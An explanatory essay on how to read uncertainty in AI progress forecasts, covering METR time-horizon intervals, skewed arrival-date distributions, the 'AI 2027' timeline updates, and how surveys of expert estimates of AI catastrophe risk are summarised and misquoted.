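The best-known measurement of AI progress is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed 50 percent of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the results. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for 12 hours.

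METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100 percent for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

- chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b is how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

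*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Those figures imply a b of about 0.81, and the curve then gives GPT-5 an 86 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 26 percent chance on an eight-hour one. These percentages are averages over varied tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

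METR also publishes a 95 percent confidence interval for each horizon. For two of Anthropic's models, the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1 hour 49 minutes | 5 hours |
| Estimate | 4 hours 49 minutes | 12 hours |
| High end | 20 hours 25 minutes | 66 hours |
| Estimate minus low end | 3 hours | 7 hours |
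| High end minus estimate | 16 hours | 54 hours |

One reason is that a success rate can't go above 100 percent, so equal errors in the success rate produce very unequal errors in the horizon. If METR had only two-hour tasks and b was the same as for GPT-5, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete 81 percent of them. If bad luck lowered the rate to 68 percent, the curve would give a horizon of 5 hours. If good luck raised it by about as much, to 94.5 percent, the curve would give 66 hours.

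Longer tasks would make it possible to distinguish models with long time horizons. On 60-hour tasks, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed 21 percent of the time and a model with a 66-hour horizon 52 percent of the time. A few dozen such tasks would be enough to tell the two apart. But METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to its note on modelling assumptions (2026). When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI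 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Such an interval shows which time horizons the test results could rule out. Readers can easily mistake its long upper side for a belief that the model may be far better than the estimate. METR said the high upper end for Opus 4.5 didn't reflect the model's actual capabilities, and that it would be surprised if further work showed a horizon of 20 hours or more. METR's own predictive distribution, which also draws on experience with the model, would have had a shorter upper tail.

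The intervals also leave out some errors. In its note, METR found that other reasonable curves would cut the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent, which would turn 12 hours into about 8. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated the human completion times as uncertain too, which widened the intervals by 14 percent. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does the same work in their regular job. That would make the horizons too high if they are read as the time experienced workers would need.

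The rate of growth is less sensitive to these choices. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But when METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026).

Forecasters use the doubling time to turn a horizon into a date, and this reverses the skew. Suppose they want to know when a model will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a working month. If the horizon starts at the central estimate of 12 hours and doubles every 131 days, this takes about 500 days. It takes about 660 days from the low end of 5 hours, and about 175 days from the high end of 66 hours. The range of dates is therefore wider on the early side, because the date could be 325 days earlier than the central one but only 160 days later. With a doubling time of 165 days, the central figure rises to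 about 630 days, so uncertainty about the trend also matters.

Extrapolation also assumes that each doubling of task length is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for the models, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models would appear to improve rapidly on METR's chart while they crossed the 2-to-30-minute range.

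### How people quoted the horizons

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing over their scores on METR's chart and investors studying it closely. The chart shows a dot for each model. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) listed the estimates for five models, from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and noted that hovering over the Opus 4.6 dot reveals an interval of 5 to 66 hours. He added that the Opus 4.6 estimate was double that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether this acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

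Other commentators quoted a single number. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, wrote that the models were up to "sixteen hours now", with the caveats that the figure is for 50 percent success and covers only software tasks. Both caveats are important, but neither addresses how uncertain the estimate is. METR's own warning also begins at sixteen hours.

In the Bank of England's experiment with chart formats, half the public thought that a single-number forecast showed little uncertainty. If people read AI measurements the same way, they will think METR's estimate of 12 hours is far more precise than it is. Printing only the interval of 5 to 66 hours could lead them to overestimate instead. Most of the officials in the snowfall survey prepared for the midpoint of a range, which here would be 35.5 hours, about three times METR's estimate. Both inferences rest on studies of inflation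 and snowfall forecasts, and readers of AI news may behave differently.

METR's chart also has a logarithmic scale, which hides much of the skew. The upper side of the Opus 4.6 interval is nearly eight times as long as the lower side in hours, but only about twice as long on the chart.

### Why arrival dates have a long late tail

An arrival date is the date when AI first reaches some milestone, such as doing all the work of a software engineer. A forecaster can rule out past dates because AI hasn't reached the milestone yet, but the delay has no upper limit. Funding could run out, governments could restrict development, or the last few skills could prove much harder than the rest. The forecaster may also think the milestone will never happen. The forecast distribution therefore has a sharp cutoff at the present and a long tail into the future.

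At the start of 2027, a forecaster might give a 10 percent chance that AI never reaches a certain milestone. If AI does reach it, the forecaster's distribution for the wait is lognormal with a median of 4 years and a log standard deviation of 1.

| | Years from the start of 2027 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.2 | early 2028 |
| Mode | 1.5 | mid-2028 |
| 25th percentile | 2.2 | early 2029 |
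| Median | 4.6 | mid-2031 |
| 75th percentile | 10.5 | mid-2037 |
| 90th percentile | none | none |
| Mean | none | none |

The last two rows are empty because of the 10 percent given to "never". The probability of arrival climbs towards 90 percent but doesn't reach it on any date, so an equal-tailed 80 percent range has a start but no end. If there is any chance of "never", however small, there is also no finite mean wait. A forecaster can still give a mean wait of 6.6 years, assuming the milestone arrives, but anyone who quotes that figure has to include the assumption.

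The most likely single year is 2028, with a probability of about 1 in 7, but there is a 78 percent chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year. A headline reading "expert predicts 2028" would be a defensible report of the mode, but if 2028 ended without the milestone, most readers would probably call the expert wrong.

The median also moves as time passes. If 2028 ends without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, they have to move the probability assigned to 2027 and 2028 to later dates and to "never". The median moves from mid-2031 to spring 2033, and the chance of "never" rises to 13 percent. This may look like a change of mind, but it follows from the original forecast once those two years are ruled out.

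The long tail matters less in preparing for a dangerous AI capability than in preparing for snow or repairs, because the main fear is an early arrival, which is on the short side of the distribution. By the cost-ratio rule, if each year of being unready is three times as bad as each year of being ready too soon, the best date to be ready is the 25th percentile, early 2029. If it is nine times as bad, the best date is early 2028. Those dates would hardly change whether the late tail ended in 2060 or 2100.

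### What a logarithmic answer scale adds

Some of the skew in a forecast may come from the form the forecaster filled in. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made on the forecasting website Metaculus in the summer of 2022. Three questions asked for total mpox cases in Europe, the United States and Canada, and used a logarithmic scale. Two others asked how many countries and how many US states would report cases, and used an ordinary scale. A sixth was a yes-or-no question about an emergency declaration.

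Metaculus users draw their forecasts by dragging sliders under a hump-shaped curve. If the scale is logarithmic, a hump that looks symmetric on the screen is right-skewed on an ordinary scale. For example, if a user centres the hump on 1,000 cases and puts half the probability between 500 and 2,000, then on an ordinary scale with no outer limits the most probable number is about 390, the mean is about 2,160 and there is a 10 percent chance of more than 4,000 cases. The user may have intended all of this or may have meant only "about 1,000".

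As expected, McAndrew and colleagues found that forecasts on the logarithmic scale were skewed to the right, more so at longer horizons, while those on the ordinary scale showed little skew. The combined forecasts also stayed wide as the deadline approached. One week before the deadline for Canada, the forecast's 10th percentile was 38 cases, although the country had already recorded 260.

The extra skew may even have helped, because most people underestimated the outbreak and the long upper tail put some probability on the large numbers that occurred. Forecasts on the logarithmic scale scored better on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). All the case totals used one scale and the counts of places used the other, so the effect of the scale can't be separated from the effect of the subject. McAndrew and colleagues say they can't tell whether forecasters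 misunderstood what they were submitting, and recommend a randomised experiment that asks the same question on both scales.

The same conversion would apply to a question about years until an AI milestone if the website used a logarithmic scale. A long tail of late dates could then reflect real doubt, the slider's scale, or both. Asking forecasters directly for the chance of arrival after, say, 2040 would help to separate the two.

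In the study, the modes of people's forecasts also tended to follow the latest number they had seen, even though case totals could only rise. If people forecasting AI capabilities anchored on the newest model in the same way, their modes would be too low on any measure that keeps growing.

### Mode and median in "AI 2027"

The confusion between a most likely year and a median became public with "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the group. In the scenario, AI coding agents speed up AI research during 2027, pass human ability in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028.

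*Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was writing, but that they kept 2027 in the title because it was still his mode. The post was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The other authors had later medians, so the title year was earlier than the group's median.

A detailed scenario has to be set in a particular year, and the mode is a natural choice. But the title and web address then included that year without the medians. Even readers who knew that 2027 was the most likely year might have overestimated its probability, as people did in the experiments with laptop batteries and shrinking jeans. Those experiments didn't test AI forecasts, though, and a date several years away may sound less certain than a battery life.

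By January 2026, news coverage was describing a delay. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article, reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. Its headline says the end is coming later. But it also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that some team members had expected later dates, and it quoted Kokotajlo as writing that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a little longer still.

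If the new figure was a median, the comparison was between a mode and a median. In the worked example above, the mode and median of one unchanged forecast are three years apart. Part of the apparent delay could come from that gap and part from the months that had passed without the milestone, so the group's view may have changed less than the figures suggest. It did change somewhat, since Kokotajlo said progress had been slower than in the scenario.

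The dates then moved the other way.

| Published | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's mode 2027, median 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo's median around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | "likely" in 2027, according to all the authors |

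The rows cover different milestones, so they don't form a single series. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The only rows that can be compared directly are the two for the Automated Coder and the last two. In both pairs, the forecast date moved earlier.

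### The November 2026 update

The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who wrote in the subtitle that it looks like the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all. Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

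They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
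| Extending the growth in software speed-up for each point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 speed-up | median of February 2027 |

Each row gives one or two central figures, so the spread from February 2027 to mid-2028 shows how far the methods disagree. It isn't an outer range like the one in a snowfall forecast. All the methods extend recent trends, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. Only a distribution from a single forecaster shows how much probability lies beyond mid-2028.

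In the summary, Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This range is easy to misread because it is a range of probabilities for one date. It leaves a 35 to 65 percent chance that such AI will arrive in 2028 or later, or never, and does not show how that chance is spread over the years.

The word "likely" is also vague here, because official scales differ on whether it covers a 60 percent chance. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which removes one cause of late arrivals, and the same post calls for AI companies to pause or slow down. Readers who want the overall chance of arrival have to lower the stated probability to account for a possible slowdown.

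Much of this was lost when the forecasts were quoted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opened with Kokotajlo's statement that it seems the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", which gives no probability. The article added that even people in the AI safety community mostly expect the extreme risks a few years from now and don't regard them as inevitable. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even and worried that people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He advised readers to have some plans that would work if the crucial events came in 2027 and others that would work if they didn't.

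### Early and late misses

Half the outcomes of a calibrated forecast come before the median, as with the repairs, so a long late tail doesn't mean that surprises usually come late. If milestones keep arriving before the median, the forecasts are biased towards late dates. The long tail makes this bias harder to notice because it looks like caution.

The acceleration at Anthropic is a strong recent example of an early surprise. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence, because the forecasters' evidence and modelling had improved. Less than three months later, they inferred the 1.7-times speed-up. Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected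 a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The size of both misses depends on METR's estimate. If the true acceleration were at the bottom of METR's range, 1.3, it would match the top of Greenblatt's range, and the part due to AI would be a speed-up of about 1.2 instead of 1.7. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Unlike measured snowfall, the outcome here is itself an uncertain estimate. The two misses also aren't independent, because both come from the same surprising report.

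Other predictions came true late. According to a commenter on tdo's post, "AI 2027" predicted that models would score 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64 percent when the scenario came out and 75 percent after GPT-5, so models had made about half the predicted gain. Another commenter read the scenario's chart as putting the 80 percent time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. METR's highest published 50 percent horizon at that point was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Opus 4.5, which would correspond to an 80 percent horizon of less than an hour with GPT-5's value of b.

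Forecasts based on benchmarks may also overestimate how quickly AI improves at ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with data on how AI companies use their own models. He found that the length of real tasks AI could do inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either "AI 2027" or extensions of METR's chart would predict.

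OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has figures that allow a rough check.

| Length of research task | Agents' success rate, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve through the two rows gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. That growth is rapid, but it starts well below METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 80 percent horizon barely changes, from about 13 minutes to 16, which agrees with Naam. The 80 percent figures are weak because they extend a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The models and tasks also differ from METR's. Still, forecasters looking at the same company could disagree about whether progress was fast, depending on the success rate they cared about.

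Forecast errors can also differ by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A forecaster could therefore underestimate progress in coding and overestimate progress in research judgement in the same year. Averaging these errors would hide both, because they would largely cancel out.

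These cases aren't a reliable track record, because people noticed them for being striking, several concern the same scenario, and the predictions rarely came with percentiles that would show how surprised the forecaster should have been. They are enough to reject the idea that AI milestones always come later than forecast, but not to justify shifting every forecast earlier. The International Monetary Fund's past errors on inflation were similarly a poor guide to its next ones.

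The boundary effect will soon apply to the forecasts for 2027. In *AI #194*, thezvi predicts that if the world isn't transformed in 2027, some people will say that everyone who thought it possible has been discredited. He thinks those who thought it possible should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance, while others had given him almost none.

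A miss should count only slightly against a forecaster who gave the event a moderate probability. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, and another gives 45 percent. If it doesn't arrive that year, the first had given that outcome 40 percent and the second 55 percent, so the result favours the second by about 1.4 to 1. If it does arrive, the result favours the first by about 1.3 to 1. Had the first forecaster given 99 percent, a miss would favour the second by 55 to 1. Readers in 2028 can tell a moderate forecast from an overconfident one only if they know which probability each forecaster gave.

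## Estimates of AI risk

When one forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance and another gives it 45, a journalist may report the chance as "45 to 60 percent". This range records a disagreement between two people, not one forecaster's predictive distribution, although it looks like a range forecast for snow or repairs. An AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the outcome can't fall inside a range of probabilities, and the range has no coverage to check.

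One person can also be unsure of their own probability. A forecaster might think advanced AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with no risk of catastrophe, or hard to control, with a 20 percent risk. That forecaster's overall probability is 10 percent, and for a single decision it works like any other 10 percent chance. The spread from 0 to 20 percent is still useful because it shows how far new evidence could move the forecast.

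A full forecast of a quantity, such as the share of working hours that AI assists, has to combine disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts. If the split is exactly even, a range built only from the experts' central answers will be about 30 percent too narrow.

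### Ten experts, three summaries

Suppose ten experts give 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 60 percent for an AI catastrophe this century. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 12.1 percent.

A third summary is the average of the log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The ten log-odds average −2.84, which converts to odds of 0.058 (about 1 to 17) and a probability of 5.5 percent.

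The three summaries react differently when one expert changes their answer.

| | Original answers | Highest answer rises from 60% to 90% | One lowest answer falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 12.1% | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Average of log-odds | 5.5% | 6.5% | 3.5% |

The median gives the typical expert's estimate. One careless or attention-seeking answer can't move it far, but the median doesn't show how worried the most worried experts are.

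The mean suits a reader who has to act and thinks each expert is equally likely to be the one worth believing. Multiplying it by the size of the loss gives the expected loss. But two people's answers account for 9 of its 12.1 points, so it depends heavily on whether those two thought carefully.

Averaging log-odds gives about the same weight to a move from 1 to 2 percent as to a move from 30 to 46 percent, since both double the odds. If a discovery doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, and the pooled estimate rises from 5.5 to 10.4 percent whether the reader pools before or after the discovery. With the mean, the order matters. Averaging the ten updated answers gives 18.0 percent, while doubling the odds of the original mean gives 21.6 percent. A defender of the mean can reply that the discovery should also increase trust in the experts who had given high answers, which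 would make 21.6 percent correct.

The drawback of pooling by log-odds is that the result is sensitive to tiny probabilities. Few people can say whether they mean 1 percent or 0.01 percent, yet if one of the ten experts gave the lower figure instead of the higher, the pooled estimate would fall by more than a third. A single answer of zero would make the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other nine experts thought.

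A "middle half" band is no better at showing the high answers. It runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest, here 2 to 10 percent, and the mean lies above it. Someone who reads that "experts mostly say 2 to 10 percent" is unlikely to guess that two of the ten said 30 percent or more. With so few experts, the simplest remedy is to print every answer.

The choice of summary matters even more when forecasters split into two camps. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes 22 forecasters who disagreed about the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. With the groups weighted equally, the mean is 10 percent and averaging the log-odds gives 1.7 percent, neither of which is close to what either group believed.

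### What AI researchers answered

The most quoted figures come from surveys that a project led by Katja Grace has run since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who answered this question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

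The next round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Researchers answered it in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, says that the team invited 19,874 people and had a response rate of 10 percent. The median was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 percent for what appears to be the same survey.

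Even if everyone in the lower three quarters had given the highest answer those quartiles allow, they would contribute only 9 points to the mean. The top quarter therefore contributes at least half of the mean, and its answers must average more than 35 percent. A chart of the middle half, from 1 to 25 percent, would leave out that entire top quarter.

The median estimate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. Answers like these tend to cluster on round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from one popular answer to the next. Portfolio reports that 51 percent of researchers, across three versions of the question, gave an answer of at least 10 percent. If two in a hundred of them had answered a little lower, the median would have dropped below 10 percent.

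The survey team thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the sample draws on. All the answers also predate the advances of 2025 and 2026.

People tend to change the median's meaning when they repeat it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described it as something like a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But the question also covers a future in which people survive but are disempowered, and it does not specify that we keep building AI.

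People who ask a chatbot instead will see much less disagreement. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. He thinks the answers probably repeat what people have written, including the surveys, so they shouldn't count as 241 further opinions. When models reasoned for longer, their central estimates barely changed, but the upper ends of their own 90 percent intervals rose.

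### Other surveys and panels

The best-known exercise before these results was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023. Its domain experts put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent. Its superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, put it at roughly a tenth of that.

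The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues described. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked experts about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. *AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports a survey of national security practitioners. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* covers a Cybernews survey of AI researchers. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring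 risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers a Swedish newspaper's poll of Nordic experts.

| Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100, after slow progress to 2030 | median 2% |
| The same experts | The same event, after rapid progress to 2030 | median 10% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | By 2030, over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
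| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million | 40% of them gave 5% or more |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | AI catastrophe this century | over 40% of them gave 10% or more |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts, November 2026 | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050 | highest answers 60 to 80% |

"Ten percent" appears three times in the right-hand column and refers to a different event each time. The MIT threshold is by far the easiest to reach, since $100 billion in losses, for example from a wave of crime, is enough. A politician who quotes the MIT and AI Impacts figures together as "10 percent for catastrophe" is combining losses on that scale with the end of human control.

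Results that give only the share of people above a cut-off also leave out how widely the answers varied. If 40 percent of security practitioners gave estimates of 5 percent or more, the median was below 5 percent, but the highest estimate could have been 6 percent or 90 percent.

Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, before the event began. The 2023 survey used nearly the same wording and had a mean of 16.2 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Selection can lower estimates among AI researchers, many of whom have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

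Some experts won't give a number. In the Nordic poll, one group said that far too little is known to make an estimate. Medians and means exclude these experts, which makes the field look more willing to quantify the risk than it is.

### When the loss itself has a long tail

Forecasts of how large a harm will be are closer to the engineer's repair forecast, because the outcome will be an amount. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast for 2031 if AI progresses rapidly is $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

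A lognormal distribution with those two percentiles has a log standard deviation of 0.42. Its equal-tailed likely band runs from the 25th percentile, $53 billion, to $93 billion, and the expected loss is about $76 billion.

| 2031 losses | Probability | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below $53 billion | 25% | 14% |
| $53 billion to $93 billion | 50% | 46% |
| Above $93 billion | 25% | 40% |

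Outcomes above the likely band have only a 25 percent chance but account for 40 percent of the expected loss, so an official who budgets only for the band leaves out the years with the largest losses.

The lognormal shape is an assumption, and the two published percentiles aren't enough to confirm it. The tail could be much heavier. Suppose that above $93 billion, each doubling of the loss cuts the chance of exceeding it by three-quarters. The median and the 75th percentile stay the same, but the chance of losses over $200 billion rises from 0.6 percent to 5.4 percent. The expected loss rises to $92 billion, and half of it comes from losses above the band. For an insurer covering only the part of the loss above $93 billion, the fair price would rise from about $7 billion to $23 billion.

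These forecasts may be too low. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, and two more doublings at that pace would bring them to about $84 billion in 2031. That is above the experts' median forecast even for rapid AI progress. But this trend covers only three years, and reported losses depend partly on how many victims contact the FBI.

The figures also cover all cyber-enabled crime, whether or not the criminals used AI. The closest thing to an estimate of AI's effect is the gap between the two scenarios, $70 billion in one and $46 billion in the one with slow progress. Even today's global losses are uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviewed 27 estimates and noted that security companies have a commercial incentive to publish high ones.

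The MIT study came closer to collecting whole distributions, because its experts divided their probability among five levels of severity. IDM reports that the experts put some probability on the middle levels and some on the catastrophic one, and were less sure how large the harm would be than whether it would occur. But the top level of the scale MIT FutureTech published covers economic losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. A 10 percent chance of that level could mean an expected loss of $10 billion or $1 trillion, depending on where in the level the loss would fall.

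### What official documents print

The most prominent official document is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that began at the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety. Its 2026 edition describes much of the uncertainty in words. It cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Computer Weekly quotes it as saying that progress in capabilities could plateau, slow, remain steady or accelerate dramatically.

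Neither statement includes a probability. "Vary widely" could describe answers from 1 to 10 percent or from 0 to 70 percent, and the four paths for progress cover nearly everything that could happen. Climate scientists following the IPCC's guidance would have to choose a word with a defined probability or explain why they couldn't.

There are good reasons for the caution. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* explains that the report's purpose is to synthesise evidence and that it makes no specific policy recommendations. A single pooled figure for loss of control would also hide the split between the two camps, and newspapers would probably quote it without the definition. A better compromise would be to print the spread of answers from a named survey, with the exact question and the share of experts who gave more than, say, 25 percent. That would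 show the disagreement and still give officials figures they could use.

### Whether to plan on the upper tail

Planning on the upper tail of a cybercrime loss estimate means preparing for a large loss that could occur, while planning on the upper tail of a survey of probabilities means believing the most worried experts. The mean already counts those experts in proportion to their number, so an official who starts from the mean and then adds a margin because some answers were higher counts them twice. Members of the public who take the top of a risk range as the true figure, as some did in the Oregon studies, go further and ignore all the other experts.

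The argument for precaution doesn't depend on the highest estimates. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* holds that even a 1 percent chance that humanity will develop, within a decade, technology it might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk of disaster from a plane or a drug. Many risk-management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

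Under the cost-ratio rule, the choice of summary matters when the threshold for action falls between the summaries. Suppose a precaution costs 1 percent of the loss from a catastrophe. If it would remove the whole risk, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 1 percent, and all three summaries of the ten experts' estimates (5, 5.5 and 12.1 percent) exceed that. If it would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and only the mean, 12.1 percent, exceeds it. Most real policies would probably remove only part of the risk, so officials can't always avoid choosing between the summaries.

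Low estimates also need careful reading. A commenter on Hanania's article argued that some optimistic forecasts must already assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Using those forecasts as a reason not to regulate would then be circular. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute panel did assume government action, expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

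Critics reply that the numbers are too weak for any of these calculations. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that a figure like 10 percent sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that the odds cannot be determined scientifically, and that "doom" means extinction to some people and something less to others. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to how AI Impacts framed its question.

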